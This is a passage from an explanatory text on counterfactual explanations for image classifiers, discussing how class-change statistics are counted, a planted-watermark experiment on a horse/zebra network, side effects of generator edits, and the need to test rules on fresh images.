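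CoF(name) = number of parts with that name whose edit changes the class

The edit determines which property the table is about. In one experiment, Hinns and Martens coloured the background of each handwritten digit according to its class and trained a network on these images. They then switched each background to the colour of the next class, and the network's answers changed accordingly.

They also tested a network trained on the Biased Action Recognition photographs. It classified 99.43% of the training images correctly but only 21.41% of the test images, which showed, for example, climbers on indoor walls instead of outdoor rock. For climbing, blurring rock accounted for 46.2% of the class changes, and blurring trees was next at 11.7%. These are shares of the successful edits, so they don't measure how often blurring the rock changed the class. Rock might have the largest share partly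 because it appears in most of the photographs.

An experiment with planted watermarks shows how much the method of counting matters. Hinns and Martens added watermarks to 10% of the horse photographs used to train a network that separates horses from zebras:

| Edited part | Class changes, as a share of all images | Class changes, as a share of the times the part was found |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 5.3% | 16.3% |
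| Grass | 4.6% | 15% or less |
| Watermark | 1.2% | 24.5% |

The watermark is far down the list in the first count because few images have one. In the second count it comes first, narrowly ahead of banners (23.8%) and rocks (21.7%), which nobody had planted. The software also painted over the watermarks but blurred most other parts. A reader who didn't already know about the watermark might have investigated the rocks first.

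The network also gave the same answer about three times out of four when the watermark was removed, so "horse if and only if there is a watermark" is false. The network had presumably learned to recognise horses as well. To find out whether a watermark is enough to produce the answer "horse", someone would have to paste one onto pictures of zebras.

Hinns and Martens also looked at the watermark's position, spreading watermarks evenly over the four corners. The bottom left corner accounted for 29.6% of the class changes caused by the watermark, the top left for 25.9% and each of the others for 22.2%. They call the difference very small but suggest investigating it further. The percentages match counts of 8, 7, 6 and 6. If those are the counts, a single photograph could change the order.

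### When the edit causes the change

Hinns and Martens argue that counterfactuals are always faithful because the class did change. This is true of the edited image, but the model may have responded to a side effect of the edit rather than to the loss of the part listed in the table.

One test used an image generator to replace the water around rowing boats with grass. A ResNet-50's prediction changed for 68.8% of the river images and 71.5% of the sea images. This suggests that the network relies on water, but the generator sometimes also altered the faces of people in the boats or wrote text across the grass, and some of the changed predictions may have come from these faults. Using the same generator to replace the water with different water would have given an estimate of how many.

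Atrey and colleagues point out that an edit can mislead by distorting the pixels without producing a picture the model could normally encounter, as the dark patches did in the breast MRI study. ToyBox avoids this problem because the game draws every altered screen itself. Photographs aren't drawn by a program, so a tester can instead try several kinds of edit and check whether the results agree, or look for real photographs that already have the right combination, such as a husky on a beach.

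An edit can also look natural and still change more than the tester intended. Atrey and colleagues call this a fat-hand intervention, a term from research on causation. Replacing snow with grass makes a picture darker and greener, and removes the light that snow reflects onto an animal's fur. If the label changes, any of these changes could be the reason. The tester can test each side effect separately, for example by darkening the snow without removing it. If that alone changes the label from "wolf" to "husky", the rule should be about brightness.

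### Rules that hold only for the tested images

Even a clean edit tests a rule only on the images that were edited. Hinns and Martens calculated the percentages for horses and zebras on training images, and a network may behave differently on new ones. Similarly, if a tester revises a rule after each of 20 failures, the rule may fit the test images only because the tester adjusted it to them, so the final version needs to be tested on new images.

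By the earlier sampling calculation, a rule that is right on all of 100 randomly chosen fresh images could still be wrong on up to about 3% of images from the same source. This limit applies only to that source, so a hospital that buys a new scanner has to repeat the test with the new scanner's images.
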